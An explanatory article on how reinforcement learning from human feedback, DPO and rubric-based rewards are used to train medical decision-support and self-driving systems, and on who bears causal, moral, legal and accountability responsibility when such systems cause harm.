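# Training AI on Human Feedback in Medicine and Self-Driving: Who Answers for Errors

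## How systems are trained on human preferences, and what it means to answer for harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which output is better. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern method to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between stretches of play by programs learning Atari video games. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, whose makers said they had used it to train the product.

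Researchers and companies now use the same kind of training on software that advises clinicians and software that drives cars, where a bad output can injure someone. Such an output involves the people who rated examples months earlier, the engineers who turned those ratings into a training signal, the company that released the product, and often a doctor or driver whose job was to catch the mistake. Deciding which of them should answer for the injury requires knowing what each of them decided and could see, which depends a good deal on how the system was trained.

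### From a pretrained model to a preference label

Preference training starts with a model that already has some competence. A language model gains this in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. At that stage it does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with an online gambling deadline and a convention on plant varieties. Developers therefore show the model example answers to copy, about 10,000 in the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

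Driving models also start by imitation, learning to reproduce the path an expert human driver took. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey research on the training that follows and explain why imitation falls short. Small errors build up as the car drives, so a slight drift from the centre of the lane can eventually carry it off the road. The imitation score also measures only distance from the expert's path, so a smooth drive can score the same as one full of hard braking.

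Comparisons provide some information that copying doesn't. Developers have the model produce two outputs for the same input and ask a person, called a rater, which is better. The rater may be a crowdworker, a clinician, a driver or a user, and the recorded answer is called a preference label. This method is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it or specify a reward for it by hand (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

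A preference label records only that a rater preferred output A to output B for a given input, not why or by how much. A doctor who picks the less dangerous of two bad dosing answers produces the same label as a doctor who picks an excellent answer over a good one.

The company also makes several decisions that no rater controls. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists them as choosing the raters, writing their instructions, checking their work and combining their answers. The method of combining answers affects what the model learns. If two of three clinicians prefer A, a majority vote records a win for A and drops the third clinician's doubt from the data. If the designers keep the proportion instead, the model learns from a two-thirds preference.

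### From labels to scores

Nobody can label every output a system might produce, so developers train a reward model, which gives any output a single number. To connect the numbers with the labels, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ is the score of output A and $r(B)$ the score of output B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

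The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 69 times in 100.

Training compares such predictions with the recorded labels. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty here is about 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.17, and training shifts the scores to raise B's predicted probability. Over many thousands of labels, the reward model learns to imitate the raters, and it can then score outputs that no person has seen. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this step and another 31,000 for the next, in which the reward model alone grades the outputs.

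The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 0.69. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no score means "safe". A high score ranks an answer above other answers to the same question, but all of them may be bad.

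### From scores to behaviour

In the last step developers adjust the system itself. Engineers call the system at this point a policy, written $\pi$: for each input $x$ it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. Reinforcement learning has the policy produce outputs, obtains their scores from the reward model, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \text{KL}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

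The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this step. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the main reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, so its scores become meaningless if the policy moves too far from them. Even with the penalty, a learned reward can go wrong in ways nobody intended.

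This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. To see what $\beta$ does, suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives answer A 69% of the time, which matches the raters' predicted split. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 83% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 99.97%.

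So training can make a system almost always act on a preference that nearly a third of raters would dispute. Real training only approximates this optimum, over far more possible outputs, but it pushes the system in the same direction. An engineer set $\beta$, and the raters probably never heard of it.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective more directly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the score in terms of the policy. An output's score equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability of giving that output divided by the reference model's, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$.

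Here $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is very expensive to compute. It depends only on the input, however, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the labelled pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

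DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, so the policy doesn't have to produce new outputs during training and have them graded. Training therefore takes less compute and is more stable. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. Lambert interprets later evidence as showing that reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and says developers still use DPO widely because it is simple. Yang and colleagues report that preference methods in driving research usually skip the explicit reward model.

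A weakness of the shortcut is that its loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Suppose training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. The loss falls by the same amount as it would if training halved the preferred answer's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case, both answers become less likely, so the lost probability must go to other outputs, which the raters may never have compared. Lambert describes this pattern, which researchers call preference displacement, and notes that its practical effect is not well understood.

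DPO leaves no separate reward model for an investigator to run on a harmful answer. If the company kept the reference model, anyone with access to it and the final model can still compute an implicit score for that answer, $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Two other variants need fewer human labels. In AI feedback, another model produces the preference labels instead of a person. With a rubric reward, a grader, usually a language model, scores an output against a list of criteria, often written by experts. Much of the interest in these variants comes from their lower cost. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisier but less biased than AI labels. How the leading companies combine all these methods is mostly unknown because they do not publish their full training methods.

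### People enter twice

People judge such a system's outputs before release, when raters compare them in pairs, and again during use, when someone oversees the system. The raters' comparisons typically involve no real patient or road, so nothing is immediately at stake. The overseer, who is usually not one of the raters, sees only one output in a live situation and has no way of knowing which alternatives the raters rejected or why.

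Overseers and raters are not completely separate. Yang and colleagues describe a research method that builds preference pairs from takeovers, the moments when a human driver assumes control from the driving system. Each pair ranks the driver's correction above the system's plan, and a later version of the system learns from it. The overseer therefore becomes a rater, perhaps without thinking of it as rating. Casper and colleagues expect companies to move towards collecting feedback from the users of their products because of cost, and warn that such data can be biased or even poisoned.

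### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a hospital uses a language model that advises doctors on drug doses. During training, raters tended to prefer short, firm answers over ones that began with a request for a kidney test. The model recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

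Everyone whose conduct helped cause the harm is causally responsible for it, even if they did nothing wrong. This includes the raters, the developers, the hospital that bought the system and the doctor.

Moral responsibility is narrower, since it concerns who deserves blame. The usual conditions are that a person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, about the risk. If the man's kidney results were on the doctor's screen, she probably meets them. A rater who compared two paragraphs in good faith, with no patient in view, is much harder to blame. A product manager who had read complaints about missing kidney warnings and released the model anyway is easier to blame. Sometimes it seems that someone ought to answer for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

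Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. It does not require fault, so the doctor may have to account for her decision to a hospital review board or a medical regulator even if she did everything right. It also requires a relationship between the person who explains and the person who judges, and there are few such relationships in the chain behind an AI system. A rater might answer to the firm that hired them for the speed and consistency of their labels, but the injured man has no obvious way to make the rater explain anything.

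Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear punishment for it. It often falls on someone other than the person most to blame. Many legal systems make an employer pay for an employee's negligence, so the hospital could owe the man money even though its managers did nothing wrong.

### Advice, action and who has to watch

The dosing model provides decision support, which means it makes a recommendation and a clinician decides. The clinician can override the model by rejecting or changing its recommendation. With autonomous action, the output takes effect without a human decision in between. Medicine and driving both use both kinds of system. For example, an insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery acts on the patient directly, while a blind-spot alarm only advises the driver.

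The common vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) covers levels 0 to 5. It excludes systems that only warn the driver, because they neither take over part of the driving nor change the driver's role. For questions of responsibility, the useful part is how each level divides the work of watching the road between the driver and the system.

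| Level | What the feature does | Who has to watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, at most | The driver, who drives throughout |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The system, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and copes if something fails | The system |
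| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | The system |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. The 2021 revision named Level 1 and 2 features "driver support systems", which, as The Next Web (2021) explained, makes the human the primary actor. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but its driver is still meant to supervise it the whole time. Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop watching but has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car may warn its user, but it keeps control whatever the user does.

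Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a level describes a feature, not a vehicle. The same car can offer Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 once the driver switches the feature off. Each feature also has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as freeway traffic jams or one neighbourhood in good weather. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, objects that the levels reflect an engineer's view of the technology more than the driver's. This matters for blame because drivers can hardly meet a duty to watch if they don't know they have it.

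Even a car with an empty driver's seat may have a human overseer, perhaps in an office. The 2021 revision added terms for remote driving and for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps the car with a situation it cannot handle.

A car might brake too late for a cyclist at dusk partly because the raters whose preferences shaped its training favoured smooth braking. If the feature in use was Level 2, a driver who was reading messages failed in a duty to watch the road. If it was Level 4, a lone passenger asleep in the back had no such duty and did nothing wrong. The raters' preference contributed equally in both cases. Legislatures and courts decide who pays, so the level alone does not determine it. Some legal systems make a car's keeper compensate the victim even without fault.

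When a preference-trained system harms someone, the injured person may well have to ask three different parties to explain what happened, to compensate them and to correct the system. The doctor can explain why she accepted the dose, but not why the model recommended it. An insurer can compensate the cyclist without understanding braking or training data. Correcting the system requires access to the model, and finding the cause also requires the labels, so usually only the company that trained the system can do both.

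## Preference feedback in medical decision support

Developers of medical AI collect clinicians' judgments in at least four forms, all of which people tend to call human feedback. A clinician can set a value for each kind of mistake, choose between two answers, write the criteria for a good answer, or reject a recommendation while treating a patient. Each form requires something different from the clinician and leaves a different record for anyone who later investigates a harm.

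### Expert reward tables

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) first trained a conventional image classifier on 10,015 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles. On 1,511 new images its average accuracy was 77.8%, but it recognised only 61.4% of the melanomas. Its training accounted for how common each diagnosis was, but not for how much harm each mistake would do.

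Dermatologists then wrote a table that assigned a reward or penalty to every combination of true and predicted diagnosis. A second model took the classifier's output and learned, by reinforcement learning, to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected reward.

Suppose, for example, that a lesion has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 70% chance of being a mole. A correct answer earns 1 point, calling a mole a melanoma loses 1, and calling a melanoma a mole loses 5. The answer "mole" scores an average of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and "melanoma" scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The model should therefore answer "melanoma", even though a mole is more likely.

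With the dermatologists' real table, the model recognised 79.5% of melanomas, and its average accuracy rose slightly to 79.2%. The team also asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images and choose a treatment, with and without AI support:

| | Without AI | With the conventional model | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
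| Best management decision | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

A simpler method did as well or better in some of the team's tests. Engineers can keep the conventional model and lower the probability threshold at which it recommends removing a lesion. When the only options were to remove or dismiss, the conventional model caught 85.4% of melanomas using thresholds set by ten experts, and the model trained on the experts' rewards caught 82.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When local treatment was also possible, the threshold method mismanaged 5.2% of 307 cancerous or precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model.

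Rewards did better for patients with many moles, where the model considered all of a patient's lesions together. It recommended removing 34 of 55 early melanomas and monitoring another 11, compared with 14 removals under the standard threshold. But it also recommended monitoring 3,045 harmless lesions. Much of the overall gain seems to come from asking experts about consequences, regardless of which method uses their answers.

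The table also helps with accountability because an investigator can read the penalty for a missed melanoma and ask the dermatologists who set it to justify it. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that only physicians set the values and propose that patients help write future tables.

### Preference pairs

A reward table suits a system that picks from a short list. A language model can answer a question in many ways, so developers often compare whole answers instead. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to align the medical model MedFound with expert preferences. The developers of another model, UltraMedical, combined DPO with a related method.

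*MentalHospital* (2026) describes a model that evaluates psychiatric consultations. When the model is unsure, a clinician reviews five candidate evaluations, each with a rating and a rationale, and selects the best. The software then labels every candidate that shares the selected one's rating as preferred and the rest as rejected, so some labels go beyond what the clinician chose.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) builds preference pairs without having anyone compare answers. It marks all of the real physicians' replies to patients as preferred, and generates the rejected answers with a general-purpose model told to act as a non-expert assistant and avoid detailed diagnosis. This method yields roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs and is designed to avoid clinician labelling, because clinicians' time is expensive.

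*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) reverses the labels, using rewrites in a more soothing tone as the preferred answers and the doctors' original answers as the rejected ones. The same doctor's reply could therefore be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another.

Other preference pairs reflect different goals. In one method covered by *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model writes 20 answers, and software keeps those with the most and least word overlap with a reference answer. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) ranks a diagnostic model's possible next steps by correctness and by how little work they create for physicians. These goals may be sensible, but the developers chose them, so a company's use of DPO to train a medical model is not evidence that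 any clinician preferred its answers.

### A clear answer with a missing warning

Suppose a clinician compares two answers about whether a patient can take a common drug. She picks answer A, which is well organised and easy to follow, over answer B, which is clumsy but mentions a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous.

The label records the rater's choice but not her reason. She may not have noticed that the contraindication was left out, or may never have known about it. She may have thought it too rare to mention, or followed instructions that asked only about clarity. She deserves much more blame in some of these cases than in others.

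Training then raises A's score relative to B's, which can reinforce any feature that distinguishes the two answers, including the absence of the warning. Some evidence suggests that models learn the wrong feature. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images and write chest X-ray reports. It finds that DPO places little reward on medical phrases and can teach style instead, so the model gets better at predicting preferences while its clinical accuracy stalls. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) attributes a similar problem to the way medical reports mix important findings with irrelevant variations in wording.

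*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization* addresses this problem by building pairs that differ only in clinical content. Developers take the model's own answer and replace just the erroneous phrases. On two models, this method scored an average of 5.3 and 4.7 points higher than DPO. For the drug question, it would pair answer A with a copy that includes the warning, but someone would first have to notice that the warning was missing. Automatic filters can also remove such pairs. Bhujel discards any pair whose answers are too similar in meaning, to make the difference between good and bad answers clear.

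### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric lists the warning as a separate item to check. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 unique criteria.

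The physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, applies them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That is reassuring only to the extent that doctors agree, and they may often disagree on psychiatric questions, for instance.

Its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: care consultations, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians write each rubric and settle disagreements over three phases. TechTarget reported that OpenAI presented the benchmark alongside its product ChatGPT for Clinicians.

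HealthBench uses rubrics to evaluate finished models. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProMedical* that rubrics should also be used in training. In their view, a model trained on plain pairwise labels has to infer why each answer was preferred. Serious clinical errors are rare and seldom decide a comparison, so the model may learn to associate safety with fluent writing.

ProMedical therefore scores three things separately. $P$ is the weighted share of essential points that an answer covers, from 0 to 1. $E$ is the number of extra merits, such as empathy, and $V$ is the number of safety violations. In training, the reward is

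$$\text{clip}(P + aE,\; 0,\; 1 + m) - \lambda V, \qquad \lambda \geq 1 + m$$

where $a$ sets the value of an extra merit and clipping keeps the first part between 0 and $1 + m$. Suppose $m = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$. An answer with every essential point, several extra merits and one violation scores at most 0. A plain answer with half the essential points and no violation scores 0.5. To rank two answers, ProMedical likewise compares violations first, then essential points, and only then extra merits. This prevents a clear style from compensating for a dangerous omission, provided that the rubric lists the omission as a violation.

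Rubric-based feedback depends on who wrote the rubric. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics in ProMedical's training data. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next round. Experts eventually passed 96.4% of the drafts. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers against the rubrics and matched human experts 93.2% of the time. Models therefore did most of the labelling, while physicians set the standard and checked samples.

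Geng and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on answers that licensed physicians had checked against the rubrics. It picked the safer answer in 87.4% of safety comparisons, against 65.6% for the untrained model and 77.4% for GPT-5. But the test contained only 230 such comparisons, and its rubrics came from the same process as the training data, which favours ProMedical. In the abstract, they claim gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety for the model that answers questions. In the results, those figures match the reward model's improvement at judging answers, so it's unclear how much safer the answers themselves became.

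Rubric training has also produced gains in conversation with human experts. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had an AI system practise interviewing simulated patients while another model graded the transcripts against a clinical rubric. Psychiatrists then played patients in interviews with the trained system and its untrained version, and others scored the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. The trained system scored higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

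After training, the system still failed to ask at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews. It also underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 12.9% of deliberately difficult cases, down from 30.5% before training. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the system's output can't catch an omission, because there is no harmful text to block.

### Overrides as preference signals

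Clinicians also judge AI recommendations while they work. Reviews have found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should learn from overrides instead of just trying to reduce them. A clinician who rejects recommendation $r$ and takes action $a'$ produces a preference pair about a real patient, and others can later observe the consequences.

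Clinicians may override a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians whose software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission in heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, early in her career, accepts as she does 95% of recommendations, which looks like automation bias. A simple system would count two votes for the drug and one against, although only the experienced doctor made an informed judgment.

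They distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different correction:

| Reason | Example | What developers should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions not taking a medicine, which the chart doesn't show | The patient information available to the system |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because potassium is high | The reward model |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing; they discard the record |
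| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | The estimate of the clinician's competence |

Clinicians don't usually state the reason, so software has to infer it. To separate preference from competence, Singh and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a' \text{ preferred to } r) = \text{sigmoid}\left(w(\kappa)\left[R(s, a', c) - R(s, r, c)\right]\right), \qquad w(\kappa) = w_0 + w_1 \kappa$$

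Here $s$ is the patient's condition, $R$ is the value of an action, and $\kappa$ is the clinician's estimated competence in the relevant field, between 0 and 1. A higher $\kappa$ gives a larger weight $w$, so the clinician's choice counts as stronger evidence about which action is better. Training also multiplies each record by $w$. The term $c$ is the organisational setting, including how the insurer pays, so the reward mixes clinical value with economics.

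Without the weights, training can suppress good advice that clinicians find difficult to carry out, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians lack experience with the drug and override the recommendation, so the system learns that referral is better and stops suggesting the drug. By their formulas, the 15 experts who accept it prevail only if an expert's weight is more than about 1.5 times a novice's. Whether the system keeps suggesting the drug therefore depends on constants that engineers choose.

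The estimate of competence is also somewhat circular. It starts from credentials and experience, then rises or falls with how well the reward model predicts the clinician's choices. A doctor who is right when the model is wrong can therefore look incompetent, and her objections would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and propose rejecting any reward model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. They also warn that once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer show that stopping was a mistake by accepting it.

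Override records also miss errors that clinicians don't notice. In the earlier drug question, a clinician might accept answer A without noticing the missing warning. If her patient doesn't have the rare condition, the omission causes no harm, and the record looks like informed approval.

### Rewards from patient outcomes

Researchers can also train a program directly on patient outcomes instead of anyone's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019. In one, Weng and colleagues used the hospital records of 5,565 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their program learned to recommend a blood glucose range each hour. It received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died, regardless of what any doctor thought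 of the recommendations.

Weng and colleagues estimated that following the program could reduce 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%, but they based this on simulated patient histories, and nobody had tested the program on patients. It is also hard to tell from old records whether a treatment caused an outcome, because doctors treat sicker patients differently.

Training on outcomes removes the rater, but people still decide which outcomes count. A reward for survival alone treats full recovery and survival with severe disability as equal. Prasad and colleagues drew on a hospital's existing protocol to set the reward for a program that advised when to take patients off a ventilator, and they penalised every additional hour of ventilation. Someone should therefore be able to explain why a program was given its goal.

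Outcome data also does little to correct the missing warning. Harm to patients with the rare condition would appear only after some of them had received the drug, and there might be too few cases for the program to detect a pattern. A rater who knew of the danger could in principle flag it before anyone was hurt, if the preference label had a way to record it.

### When patients and clinicians disagree

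Clinicians supply the judgments in most of these designs, but patients may have different priorities. In an experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs, patients ranked the risk of liver damage first among six considerations, followed by how they had to take the drug and how often. Their healthcare providers ranked the method and frequency last. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite this result to show what a model loses when it averages the two groups' preferences.

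PiPrO keeps the two views separate until a late step. One score comes from a patient or community description of a case and another from a physician's description. The system combines them as

$$\text{prediction} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\alpha \, s_{\text{community}} + (1 - \alpha) \, s_{\text{physician}}\right)$$

Suppose the community score is 2 and the physician score is −1. If the weight on the community score, $\alpha$, is 0.5, the prediction is 62%, and if it is 0.2, the prediction is 40%. PiPrO recommends "yes" above 50%, so changing $\alpha$ alone changes the recommendation. The system learns $\alpha$ from yes-or-no labels of whether each group endorses its recommendations, not from comparisons of two answers.

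Templin and colleagues tested PiPrO on 10,000 simulated cases, with no real patients or physicians. When they made the community labels less reliable, $\alpha$ moved towards the physicians, and when they made the physician labels more biased, it moved towards the community.

More troublingly, when only one group's labels were poor, optimising for endorsement produced worse predictions than a compromise would have. The system learned a weight near 0 or 1, while the weights that best predicted the true outcome lay between about 0.4 and 0.6. Because PiPrO uses one weight for every case, it also can't favour the patient's view on convenience and the doctor's on liver damage. The weight is at least visible, so a hospital could be required to justify it, whereas a majority vote over mixed labels weights the groups' views implicitly.

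### What companies use and disclose

Most of these designs are known only from research. The dermatology and sepsis systems were studied on images and past records, and PiPrO is a simulation. Geng and colleagues released ProMedical as a research tool and warn that it must not replace professional diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, say their psychiatric system needs more work before it is tested with real patients. The override framework grew out of a live care platform, but Singh and colleagues have not yet reported results that validate it.

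Physician review feeds into products on the market. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI went further when describing ChatGPT for Healthcare, saying that such feedback had "directly informed model training". That phrase could cover preference labels, rubric rewards, or example answers for the model to copy, and each would leave different evidence for someone tracing an error.

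Feedback from real use appears to play a smaller part. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI says it doesn't train models on conversations in that product. If so, a doctor's correction there won't affect the next model unless OpenAI learns of it some other way. Before release, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate. The figure comes from OpenAI, and such ratings can't reflect omissions that the physicians didn't notice.

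## Preference feedback in self-driving systems

Clinicians supplied or checked many of the judgments in medical research. In self-driving research, developers often use a formula or another model to pick the better of two outputs, even when they describe the training as alignment with human preferences.

The model in a self-driving system usually outputs a trajectory, a list of points that the car should pass through over the next four or five seconds. It computes the trajectory from camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Each preference pair consists of two trajectories for the same scene.

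### What imitation leaves out

Besides the build-up of small errors, Yang and colleagues point to a shortage of recoveries in the training data. Expert drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so a model that copies them has few examples of how to get back. In one remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the model drives while a teacher provides the correct action for each situation it ends up in. The model then trains on those corrections as well.

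Imitation also treats harmless and dangerous errors alike. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. Suppose the recorded driver stopped 3 metres behind a stationary car. A trajectory that ends 4 metres further forward would hit the car, while one that ends 4 metres earlier would be safe. A standard imitation loss, such as mean squared error, gives both the same penalty.

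Developers therefore refine the model after imitation, a stage that Yang and colleagues call post-training. Yang and colleagues divide the methods into four families: copying a stronger teacher, learning from preference pairs, reinforcement learning with a numerical reward, and generating several trajectories during driving and choosing the best. Preference pairs suit scenes where several trajectories are possible and the model must learn which is most appropriate. Most preference methods use DPO or a variant, so whoever or whatever builds the pairs largely sets the standard. Yang and colleagues warn that training may achieve little if the pairs don't involve real trade-offs, such as comfort against safety.

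### Human scores and driving styles

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published human judgments of trajectories. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's dataset of 4,021 20-second driving segments, which show rare situations such as animals or furniture in the road. An automated search kept about 0.1% of the miles in a 6.4-million-mile sample of driving logs, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those.

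At selected moments in Waymo's dataset, expert labellers scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. Waymo offers these scores as a benchmark, in which a new model's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its trajectory matches the ones the labellers scored. Waymo released the scores for the 479 validation segments and kept those for the test segments for a 2025 competition. Unlike preference labels, the scores show whether the best of the three trajectories was any good. However, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveCritic* that Waymo published no scoring rubric, so outsiders can't tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

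*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called TrajHF. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, wanted a model to drive in an "aggressive" style. They used records of human takeovers, sorted into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to find scenes in which driving style matters. Software then picked out the key moments, and people spot-checked the results.

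During training, TrajHF rewards a trajectory for being close to the one an aggressive human driver took in the same scene. People helped label the driving styles, but nobody compared the model's outputs to produce the reward, so the method isn't RLHF in the usual sense.

In testing, five professional annotators looked at 199 hand-picked scenes and chose which of two trajectories better fitted the requested style, without knowing which model had produced it. They judged the reward-trained model at least as good as the original in 75% of comparisons, compared with 65% for a model that had simply learned to copy the aggressive drives.

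The developers chose the driving style, and the annotators judged style rather than safety. In one example, the original model stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the retrained model crossed into the opposite lane to pass them. If such a manoeuvre injured someone, the annotators could fairly say that they had only been asked which trajectory was more aggressive.

### One researcher's choices

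DriveCritic trains a model to judge trajectories rather than to drive. It responds to a weakness in the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a widely used rule-based score. Expert human drivers average only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1 on EPDMS, partly because they lose points for leaving the lane centre or making slow progress. They often have a good reason to do so, such as edging around a stopped vehicle.

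Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs in which these rules were likely to mislead. Each pair consists of the path a human drove and an alternative from a library. The main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, judged all 1,166 test pairs. No person judged the 4,564 training pairs individually. For 2,626 of them, the team assumed the human-driven path was better, and GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938. On test pairs of the same kind, GPT-5 had matched 82% of the author's choices.

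The finished evaluator agreed with the author on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 given the same prompt and 41.4% for EPDMS. EPDMS scored low partly because the study selected pairs on which it tends to fail. Always choosing the human-driven trajectory would have matched 78.2% of the author's labels (912 of 1,166), although the evaluator isn't told which trajectory that is. Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed the evaluator's choice in 18% of pairs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and did not measure whether others would agree.

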